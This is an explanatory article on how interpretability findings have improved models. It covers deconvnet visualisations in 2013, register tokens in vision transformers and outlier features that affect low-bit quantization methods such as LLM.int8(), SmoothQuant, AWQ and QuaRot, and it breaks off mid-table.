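# Cases of interpretability findings improving model architectures, training and efficiency

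## What an interpretability finding is and how to tell whether it improved a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Engineers design the procedure but don't choose the weights themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases they don't.

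Many interpretability researchers are motivated by AI safety or curiosity, but some of their findings also apply to engineering. If a few layers of a model turn out to contribute almost nothing, an engineer can delete them so that the model needs less computation. Whether such findings have improved models is hard to establish, because a design that seems to come from a finding may have come from trial and error. The earliest notable case, from 2013, concerns an image classifier. Most later cases concern the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models.

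### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) from a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3-70B. Each layer adds something to each token's vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

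In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, layer $l$ performs two additions:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{ffn}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ holds one row per token, "attn" is the attention block and "ffn" the feed-forward block. (The equations omit a rescaling step, layer normalization, that real models also need.)

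The plus signs mean that each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can measure how much each block contributed. A researcher can also decode the vector from a middle layer as if it were the final one, a technique called the logit lens. If an engineer deletes a layer, the next one still receives a vector of the right size, so the model still runs, though perhaps badly.

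Attention is the only step in which information moves from one token to another. An attention block contains many attention heads. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that it gets by multiplying the token's vector by learned matrices. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens so far:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = (AV)\,W_O$$

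$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of one query, and $M$ is a mask that rules out later tokens. $W_O$ is a last learned matrix that turns the result back into a vector of full length. The softmax function converts a row of scores $z$ into shares:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax turns attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the three values in those proportions and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the shares always sum to 1, a head has to distribute all of its attention even when there is nothing useful to fetch. This is one way to explain attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a lot of attention without carrying relevant information.

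An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Because these two functions are separable, researchers can classify heads by role. The best-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix: $\text{ffn}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. Each entry of the intermediate result is a neuron. Researchers often describe the block as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the content that goes with it.

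### The KV cache

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each new token every head needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. These never change, because the mask keeps later tokens from influencing earlier ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. *Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (2026) describes the usual two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it generates tokens one by one and reuses the stored keys and values, which reduces the computation from quadratic in the length of the text to linear.

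The price is memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache for a text of $s$ tokens as

$$B(s) = 2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d_h \cdot s \cdot w$$

with $L$ layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, $d_h$ numbers per key, $w$ bytes per number, and a factor of 2 because there are keys and values. For Llama-3-70B that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB, and one of a million tokens needs 328 GB. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of fast memory, and the weights of this model alone take up 140 GB.

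A long cache also slows generation, because the chip has to read all of it for every new token. Serving many users at once doesn't help with this, since they can share one reading of the weights but each has their own cache. Long caches also reduce the number of requests a chip can serve at once. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one 80 GB chip, which leaves about 16 GB for caches. That is enough for a batch of roughly 50 requests at 2,000 tokens each, or one request at 100,000 tokens.

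Singh's formula also shows where engineers can save memory. They can let several query heads share one set of keys and values, as in Llama-3-70B, where eight do. Llama-3-70B needs 0.33 MB per token, while Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model without such sharing, needs 0.82 MB. Engineers can also use quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Both methods reduce the memory needed per token, but total memory still grows linearly with the number of tokens. Discarding tokens, or keeping them only for some heads, can save more, but engineers need to know which tokens and heads the model can do without. In several of the cases, interpretability research on the model's internals helps answer that question.

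### Perplexity

To say that a change made a model better or worse, one needs a measure. The most common one for language models is perplexity. Take a text of $N$ tokens that the model did not see in training, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises.

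Perplexity is an old measure that is still in use. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common yardstick for AI developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out code, and found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A curve like that compares whole models, so it can't separate the gains from better data, more computation and better architecture, which is the difficulty in deciding what deserves credit.

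Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a narrow failure. Suppose a compressed model loses one fact from early in a long document, and the probability of the right token drops from 0.9 to 0.001. If that is one token in a thousand and the other probabilities don't change, perplexity rises by only about 0.7%, but the model fails users who ask about that fact. Claims that a method doesn't raise perplexity therefore need a second test, usually one that checks whether the model can still retrieve specific items from its context.

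### What counts as an interpretability finding

An interpretability finding is a result about a network's internals, meaning its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its attention patterns, or what a particular component does. Ablation results count, because removing a head and recording what the model can no longer do shows something about that head. Benchmark scores don't count, and neither does the discovery that one architecture beats another in training. The definition also excludes what *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls "behavioural" work, which treats the model as a black box and looks only at inputs and outputs.

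The more ambitious kind of interpretability research is reverse engineering, usually called mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues break it into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, requiring explanations to be, among other things, causal and falsifiable.

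Few findings meet such standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that even induction heads fall short if one demands a complete causal path from input to output, because they account for only part of it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a much looser usage, in which "mechanistic" covers any description of a model's activations or weights. One example, from the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), is probing, which trains a small classifier on a network's activations to see what information they contain. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, but researchers now often classify it as part of that field.

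Most findings that have contributed to more efficient or better models are modest. They come from plotting attention maps, measuring which activations are unusually large, or checking how much each layer changes the residual stream. Many methods in the efficiency section of Zhang and colleagues' survey, for example, rely on what they call magnitude analysis, which ranks parts of a model by the size of some internal quantity and treats the low-ranked parts as dispensable.

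This sort of evidence is easy to gather but also easy to over-interpret. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can often mislead. The share of attention a head gives to a token shows where the head took information from, but it is weak evidence of whether that information affected the output. This may not matter to an engineer, because if deleting the ten lowest-scoring layers leaves the model's results intact, the saving is real whatever the scores meant. But that result only shows that the scores ranked the layers usefully, not that they explained how the model works.

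### Five questions about credit

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible, and they count only decisions that people would not have taken otherwise. That is a demanding test, and it helps to split it into questions that evidence can answer one at a time:

1. Did the finding come before the design?
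2. Do the designers say that it guided them?
3. Does a controlled comparison show a gain?
4. Did production systems adopt the design?
5. Would engineers have got there without the finding?

The easiest thing to check is whether the finding came before the change to the model. Suppose a laboratory trains small models with twenty different layouts and keeps the one with half the usual number of heads in the first three layers, because it runs faster at equal perplexity. The laboratory uses that layout in its next large model. A year later, other researchers examine ordinary models and discover that heads in the first three layers mostly duplicate one another. Their finding is correct and explains why the laboratory could halve the heads without raising perplexity, but it played no part in the design. Someone who reads about both results together could easily conclude that the finding led to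 the design.

If the finding had come out first but the laboratory had never read it, the dates would fit but the claim that it influenced the design would still be false, so the designers' own account matters. A paper that presents a measurement of a model's internals and then derives the design from it is decent evidence, though authors do tidy up the order of events when they write. A passing citation is weak evidence. Orgad and colleagues report that most citations of interpretability work credit it with no change to training, architecture or evaluation. Claims by third parties need particular care. For example, the same paper describes induction heads as "directly influencing" the design of Mamba, a fast alternative to the transformer, and that claim should be checked against what Mamba's designers wrote.

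A controlled comparison holds model size, training data and computing budget fixed and changes only the thing being tested. It also needs a suitable baseline. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability methods are often compared only with each other, and they want comparisons with ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. For a method that ranks layers by importance and deletes the lowest, the obvious baseline is deleting random layers, or simply the last few. If the ranking does no better, the finding behind it added nothing to the gain. Singh observes that published speedups for cache compression can barely be compared, because they rest on different workloads, chips and quality measures.

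Adoption shows that a gain held up on real workloads. Engineers can usually confirm adoption from technical reports or released code, but for closed models outsiders mostly have to guess. Adoption alone doesn't show that interpretability led to the gain. Paging, for example, is one of the most successful improvements to the KV cache and owes nothing to interpretability. It splits the cache into small blocks, much as operating systems have long done with a computer's memory. By Singh's account, older schemes wasted 60 to 80% of the cache memory, while paging wastes under 4% and is now the default in production serving software.

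Whether engineers would have made the same improvement without the finding is the hardest thing to know, since nobody can rerun the history, but there is indirect evidence. It is more likely that they would have if a second team reached the same design without knowing of the finding, if the design already existed for another purpose, or if the change is a single setting that any routine sweep would have covered. It is less likely if the design is so odd that it is hard to see why anyone would have tried it without a specific reason. Many cases probably lie in between, where the finding saved time. Orgad and colleagues describe current progress in architecture as largely trial and error, and they hope, among other things, that interpretability will shorten the list of things to try.

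Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, devote a section of their 2025 paper "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" to faster inference, better training and better-understood components. The section cites earlier work on skipping parts of the computation, but is almost entirely about what mechanistic interpretability "could" do. The conclusion also presents more efficient architectures as a possibility. The paper is about the more ambitious kind of interpretability research, so it doesn't rule out improvements that began with an attention map or a plot of activation sizes. Sharkey and colleagues also write that interpretability-based methods did not outperform black-box baselines at the time.

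## Vision models: the 2013 ImageNet visualisations and register tokens

The earliest well-documented case predates the transformer. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a neural network to win the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Entries are ranked by top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category is not among the program's five best guesses. The network had an error of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up, but it wasn't clear why it did so well. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without this understanding "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error", and they built a tool for looking inside such networks.

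### Turning activations back into pictures

The winner was a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each a grid of weights 11 by 11 pixels in size. The filters move 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the results. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a feature map. The network then sets negative values to zero (rectification), and after some layers it keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). Later layers apply these steps to the feature maps of the layer below.

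Anyone can inspect the first layer, because its filters are themselves small images. Higher layers combine feature maps, so their weights don't look like anything. For these layers Zeiler and Fergus used a "deconvnet", which runs the network backwards from one chosen activation:

1. Feed an image through the trained network, and at each pooling step record which position held the maximum.
2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
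3. Unpool: put each value back at its recorded position.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the result is an image.

The output resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with the parts that drove the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and edges in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. To check that the pictures showed what the feature maps responded to, they slid a grey square over the input. Activity in a feature map fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in its picture.

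*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method doesn't always work on networks without max pooling, and that it produced no sharp structure for the higher layers of one such network. This matters little here, because the design change came from the bottom two layers. A review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective because it usually relies on the researchers looking at them, and this objection does apply here.

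### The change to the first layer

When Zeiler and Fergus applied the tool to the 2012 architecture, they found that the first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and that some were "dead". The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling a fine texture too sparsely. They attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and halved the stride to 2, after which the aliasing disappeared and fewer filters were dead. They also noticed that a few first-layer filters dominated during training, so they rescaled any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size.

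For a baseline, they retrained the 2012 architecture and got a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, within 0.1 points of the published error. The modified network's error was 16.5%. Averaging five networks lowered the error to 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for the five-network entry of 2012. Their best combination of six networks reached 14.8% on the test set.

The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because the 1.6-point improvement can't be attributed to the filters and stride alone. The 2012 team had split its network across two GPUs and left out some connections in the middle layers, which Zeiler and Fergus restored. The new first layer also does more computation. Its filters are smaller, but a stride of 2 applies them at four times as many positions, so it needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications. Widening three middle layers, a change unrelated to the visualisations,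 cut the error by another half a point.

Someone would probably have found the same settings fairly soon without the visualisations, since anyone tuning a convolutional network would vary filter size and stride. Half of the diagnosis didn't need the deconvnet either, because the first-layer filters could be viewed directly. The published tables include no other filter sizes or strides, so we can't tell how well a blind search would have done. But Zeiler and Fergus report that they looked at the visualisations before changing the network, and the change addressed the specific fault they had seen.

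The 2013 contest is weaker evidence, though people sometimes treat it as the main proof. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists Clarifai, Zeiler's company, as the winner, with an error of 11.7% using only the contest's data and 11.2% with extra data. Zeiler and Fergus also entered from New York University and got 13.5%. Both teams credited deconvnet visualisations with helping them choose the architecture. However, Clarifai's best single network had an error of 12.5%, far below the 16.5% in the paper, and its short description gives no layer sizes, so outsiders can't work out what produced the rest of the improvement. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, nearly matched the New York entry with 13.6%. He altered the training images in more ways and combined networks that worked at different resolutions, and his description doesn't mention visualisation.

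### Artifacts in vision transformers

The second case began when LOST, an algorithm that locates objects without labels, did badly on the features of DINOv2, after working very well on those of the older DINO model. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a token. Every token can draw on every other, and an extra "class token" gathers a summary of the whole image. Other programs use the patch vectors that DINOv2 produces to outline objects or estimate depth.

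Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, plotted attention maps to find the reason. In DINOv2, the class token attended strongly to scattered spots in empty background. Similar spots appeared in DeiT-III, which was trained on labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions, but not in the original DINO.

The spots corresponded to patch vectors with unusually large norms (lengths). Most patch vectors in DINOv2 had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers were roughly ten times as long as normal vectors. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had them. They occurred in patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as those in a stretch of sky.

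Darcet and colleagues then probed single tokens with simple linear models:

| What the linear model predicts | Normal patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the photo (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

An outlier token has lost much of the information about its own patch, but a linear model can often identify what the whole picture shows from that token alone. It does so more accurately than from an ordinary patch token, by a wide margin for aircraft and most other narrow categories but by only three points for ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large, well-trained network reuses redundant patches to store and process information about the whole image. They objected only to the network doing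 this in patch tokens, because it overwrites local information that other programs need.

They fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input as separate scratch space. The registers had learned starting values, did not correspond to any patch, and were discarded at the output. After retraining with registers, the outliers among the patches were gone. The registers had the high norms instead, and a linear model could identify aircraft from a register almost as well (71.1%) as from the old outliers (73.3% in the same test). One register was enough to clean up the maps, but Darcet and colleagues settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

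The benefit depends heavily on the metric. Each cell below gives the score without registers, then with them. Segmentation is scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and object discovery by the share of images in which LOST places a box correctly.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd, lower is better) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
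| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Adding registers greatly improved object discovery in two models, though DINOv2 with registers still scored below the original DINO's 61.9. Classification barely improved. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at object discovery, apparently because LOST used a part of OpenCLIP's attention layer that already filtered out the outliers.

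The measurements deserve fairly clear credit here, although blank extra tokens were not new. As Darcet and colleagues acknowledge, the Memory Transformer had used them in 2020 to improve translation, and another team had tried learnable memory tokens when fine-tuning vision models and found that they didn't transfer well between tasks. The measurements provided a reason to include the tokens from the start of training and led to the correct prediction that the outliers would move into the registers.

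### Which models use registers

Meta released versions of DINOv2 trained with four registers, and its successor, DINOv3, also has four. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model and saw high-norm patches reappear in the background when they left registers out. Darcet and the other three researchers behind registers also worked on DINOv3, so its use of registers is not an independent endorsement. After a shortened training run, the model without any fix scored 86.4 on ImageNet and 53.2 on segmentation, and the one with registers scored 86.6 and 53.0. Two alternatives, both changes to the attention formula borrowed from language models, did slightly worse than registers on each. Siméoni and colleagues write that registers performed best, but the model without any fix was marginally better on segmentation, and differences this small could easily be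 noise. The clear advantage of registers was that they removed the high-norm outliers completely.

Other teams have adopted registers too. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated general design for vision transformers, includes four registers by default and cites Darcet and colleagues for the idea. It attributes its cleaner attention maps to both registers and a different way of encoding position, so how much registers contributed is unclear. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes many images of a scene at once, uses registers for a new purpose. Each image has its own registers, which exchange information across the whole set and are kept for later use instead of being discarded.

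Image generators that work on top of DINOv2's features also benefit. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), switching to the DINOv2 version with registers improved the standard measure of distance between generated and real images from 4.16 to 3.95 (lower is better), but precision worsened from 0.787 to 0.737.

### Registers without retraining, and problems they don't solve

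Retraining a large model just to add four tokens takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward block. These "register neurons" fire strongly at the positions where outliers then appear. Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers by copying a neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and setting its activation to zero everywhere else.

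A register can therefore be added to a finished model by appending an empty token and redirecting the register neurons' activations to it. On DINOv2, this raised the object discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8, compared with 56.2 for the version trained with registers, and matched that version on segmentation. On OpenCLIP, both this method and trained registers made almost no difference to object discovery.

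The same experiments also support the scratch-space idea better than the original probes did. A linear probe can show that a token contains information, but not that the network relies on it. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%, while redirecting them left it intact. So the model needs the outliers, but they don't have to be in the image tokens. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the outliers resemble the attention sinks of language models.

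Some of the original claims look too broad. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the larger DINOv2 models, but *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* reports them in a small DeiT-III model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) retested the claims on several architectures, and not all the claims carried over. Model size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a network develops outliers. Darcet and colleagues had already said they couldn't fully identify the cause.

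Registers also leave other faults in place. Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3's segmentation scores began to fall after about 200,000 training steps, although classification kept improving and the patch norms stayed stable. They mapped how similar each patch was to a reference patch and saw the maps become noisier as training continued. To fix this, they added a training objective called Gram anchoring, which pulls the pattern of similarities between patches back towards that of an earlier checkpoint. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. They also found that, even with registers, a few coordinates of the vector took on extremely large values in every patch of every image. Suppressing these coordinates during training made the model worse, but deleting them from the finished model changed very little.

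## Outlier features and low-bit quantization

Language models also have a few coordinates with extremely large values, like those DINOv3 could do without after training, but in language models they matter much more. They also obstruct quantization, one of the most common ways to make a model cheaper to run. Storing and multiplying numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory a model needs and nearly doubles the speed of its matrix multiplications, but the outliers make the rounding less accurate.

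### How 8-bit rounding works

The usual scheme turns each number $x$ in a table into an integer $q$ between −127 and 127, using one step size $\Delta$ for the whole table:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad q = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = q\,\Delta$$

$N$ is the number of bits, so the denominator is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The chip computes with $q$ and multiplies by $\Delta$ at the end to get back the approximate value $\hat{x}$.

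If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the step is 1/127, or about 0.008, and 0.2 becomes the integer 25, which converts back to 0.197. Adding a single value of 60 raises the step to 60/127, or about 0.47, and 0.2 rounds to 0. Everything between −1 and 1 is then rounded to one of five values (−0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0.94), so most of the information in the table is lost.

One could cut the 60 down to 1, but only if the model doesn't need it. One could also use several step sizes, but how well this works depends on where the large value is. The activations entering a layer form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate (also called a channel or feature). A chip can give each row its own step with little extra computation, because it can multiply the integers first and rescale each row of the result afterwards. It can't do this for columns, because a matrix multiplication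 sums over them, and they can't be rescaled separately after the sum. With one step per row, a single large value makes rounding coarser only in its own row, but a column of large values makes it coarser in every row.

### The discovery of outlier features

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found such columns while studying how much of a model one can remove. They worked mainly on BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, and its relatives. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalization step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Only two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, numbers 308 and 381, met this test.

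Kovaleva and colleagues then set the scaling factor and bias of those two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 numbers. BERT's cross-entropy loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the same change raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing the same number of random parameters left it at 2.00. But the model can apparently learn to work without the outliers. When they were disabled before fine-tuning BERT on a set of language tasks, scores fell by at most 2.9 points, compared with up to 44 points when they were disabled after fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues couldn't explain why the outliers appear.

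Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022, *LLM.int8()*) found the same phenomenon because 8-bit rounding kept failing on large models. The table gives the perplexities they reported on web text.

| Parameters | 32-bit | 8-bit, one step per table | 8-bit, separate steps per row | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
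| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

Plain rounding made the 13-billion-parameter model worse than one a fifth of its size. To find out why, Dettmers and colleagues searched the hidden vectors for "outlier features", which they defined as coordinates that reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates.

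The jump looks sudden when plotted against model size but smooth when plotted against perplexity. The better a model predicted text, the more outlier features it had.

Dettmers and colleagues also repeated the ablation. Setting the outlier features (at most seven) to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing seven random features raised it by about 0.1%. The large values therefore could not simply be clipped.

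### Keeping the outliers in 16 bits

Because a matrix multiplication is a sum over columns, one can split it into two sums without changing the result. LLM.int8() checks the activations as they arrive, puts every column that contains a value above 6 into a set $O$, and multiplies only the remaining columns in 8 bits:

$$XW \approx \underbrace{\sum_{h \in O} X^h W^h}_{\text{16-bit}} + S \cdot \underbrace{\sum_{h \notin O} X^h W^h}_{\text{8-bit}}$$

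$S$ holds the step sizes that convert the integers back. More than 99.9% of the values go through the 8-bit part. The method cut the memory use of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96. OPT-175B, Meta's open model of similar size, kept its 16-bit accuracy. A server with eight 24 GB gaming cards could run the quantized OPT-175B, while the largest OPT model it could hold in 16 bits had 66 billion parameters.

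The method's weakness is speed, because chips handle its mixture of formats badly. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) timed a 13-billion-parameter OPT model on a batch of four texts of 256 tokens. The model took 153 milliseconds in 16 bits and 237 with LLM.int8(). Dettmers and colleagues measured a roughly twofold speedup for multiplications as large as those in a 175-billion-parameter model, but for smaller models their method mostly saves memory.

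### Moving the outliers into the weights

Xiao and colleagues wanted a method that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout. They noted that the outliers were about 100 times larger than most activations and stayed in the same columns whatever the token, while the weights had no such outliers. In a simulation on OPT-66B, giving each column its own step preserved the accuracy (69.4% against 69.5% in 16 bits), while giving each row its own step left it at 32.9%. The fast multiplication routines on chips don't allow a step per column, but one can get a similar effect by dividing each column of the activations by a number and multiplying the matching weights by the same number:

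$$XW = \left(X\,\text{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\text{diag}(s)\,W\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

The product is unchanged, and the engineer can build most of the division into the previous layer's parameters in advance, so that part adds no computation at run time.

In the earlier example, suppose the largest weight in every column is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An ordinary column with activations up to 1 has $s_j = 1$ and doesn't change. The column with the 60 has $s_j = \sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7, so its activations now reach only 7.7. The step falls from 0.47 to 0.06, and 0.2 rounds to 3 steps, or 0.18. But the weights in that column also grow to as much as 7.7 and become harder to round. $\alpha$ controls this trade-off. On OPT-175B, the method worked only for $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, because smaller values left the activations too uneven and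 larger ones made the weights too hard to round.

With weights and activations in 8 bits, OPT-175B averaged 66.8% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 66.9% in 16 bits and 35.5% with plain rounding to 8 bits. BLOOM's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.4% with the fastest variant, and Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose from 3.32 to 3.36. The method also ran up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit computation in FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving library at the time. A 530-billion-parameter model ran on 8 GPUs instead of 16 at a similar speed.

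*AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization; Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used the same rescaling for a different purpose. It quantizes only the weights, to 4 or even 3 bits, and leaves the activations in 16. Large activations still do harm, but for a different reason. Multiplying a weight by an activation also multiplies the weight's rounding error, so errors matter most in weights multiplied by large activations.

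Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B by rounding the weights to 3 bits except for 1% of the columns, which they kept in 16:

| Which 1% of columns stayed in 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (all in 3 bits) | 23.54 |
| Random columns | 24.23 |
| Columns with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| Columns with the largest activations | 11.39 |
| All columns (no quantization) | 10.86 |

Choosing which columns to keep in 16 bits by weight size, the conventional measure of importance, hardly beat keeping none. AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor $s$ and divides their activations by $s$, so that no columns need to stay in 16 bits. The average rounding error stays at about a quarter of a step, but the activation that multiplies it is $s$ times smaller. Doubling the important columns brought perplexity down to 11.92. A factor of 4 was slightly worse (12.36), because the enlarged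 weights more often became the largest in their group, which increased the step for the other weights. AWQ therefore searches for a suitable factor for each column.

The gain on newer models was smaller. Llama-2-70B had a perplexity of 3.32 in 16 bits, 3.41 with 4-bit AWQ, and 3.46 with plain 4-bit rounding in groups of 128 weights. The gap was wider at 3 bits, where AWQ gave 3.74 and plain rounding gave 3.98.

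### Spreading the outliers by rotation

*DFRot* (2024) points out that rescaling only moves the outliers from the activations to the weights. At 4 bits there are only 15 levels, too few to represent either accurately when outliers are present. Rotation methods remove the outliers from both.

A rotation replaces each coordinate of a vector with a mixture of all the coordinates and leaves the vector's length unchanged. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, each entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or $\pm 1/64$. A value of 60 in one coordinate therefore contributes only $\pm 0.94$ to each of the 4,096 new coordinates, so none of them is an outlier.

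The model's output doesn't change, because one can undo the rotation $Q$ inside the next weight matrix:

$$(XQ)(Q^\top W) = XW$$

The engineer multiplies $Q^\top$ into the weights once, before deployment. Normalization doesn't interfere, because it divides a vector by its length, which rotation preserves. Values inside the attention and feed-forward blocks need more rotations, some of them at run time, but Hadamard rotations are fast to compute.

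Ashkboos and colleagues quantized the weights, activations and KV cache of Llama-2 models to 4 bits and measured perplexity. QUIK, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, works more like LLM.int8() and keeps 256 outlier columns in higher precision.

| Model | 16-bit | SmoothQuant, 4-bit | QUIK, 4-bit | QuaRot, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 83.12 | 8.87 | 6.10 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 35.88 | 7.78 | 5.40 |
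| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | – | 6.91 | 3.79 |

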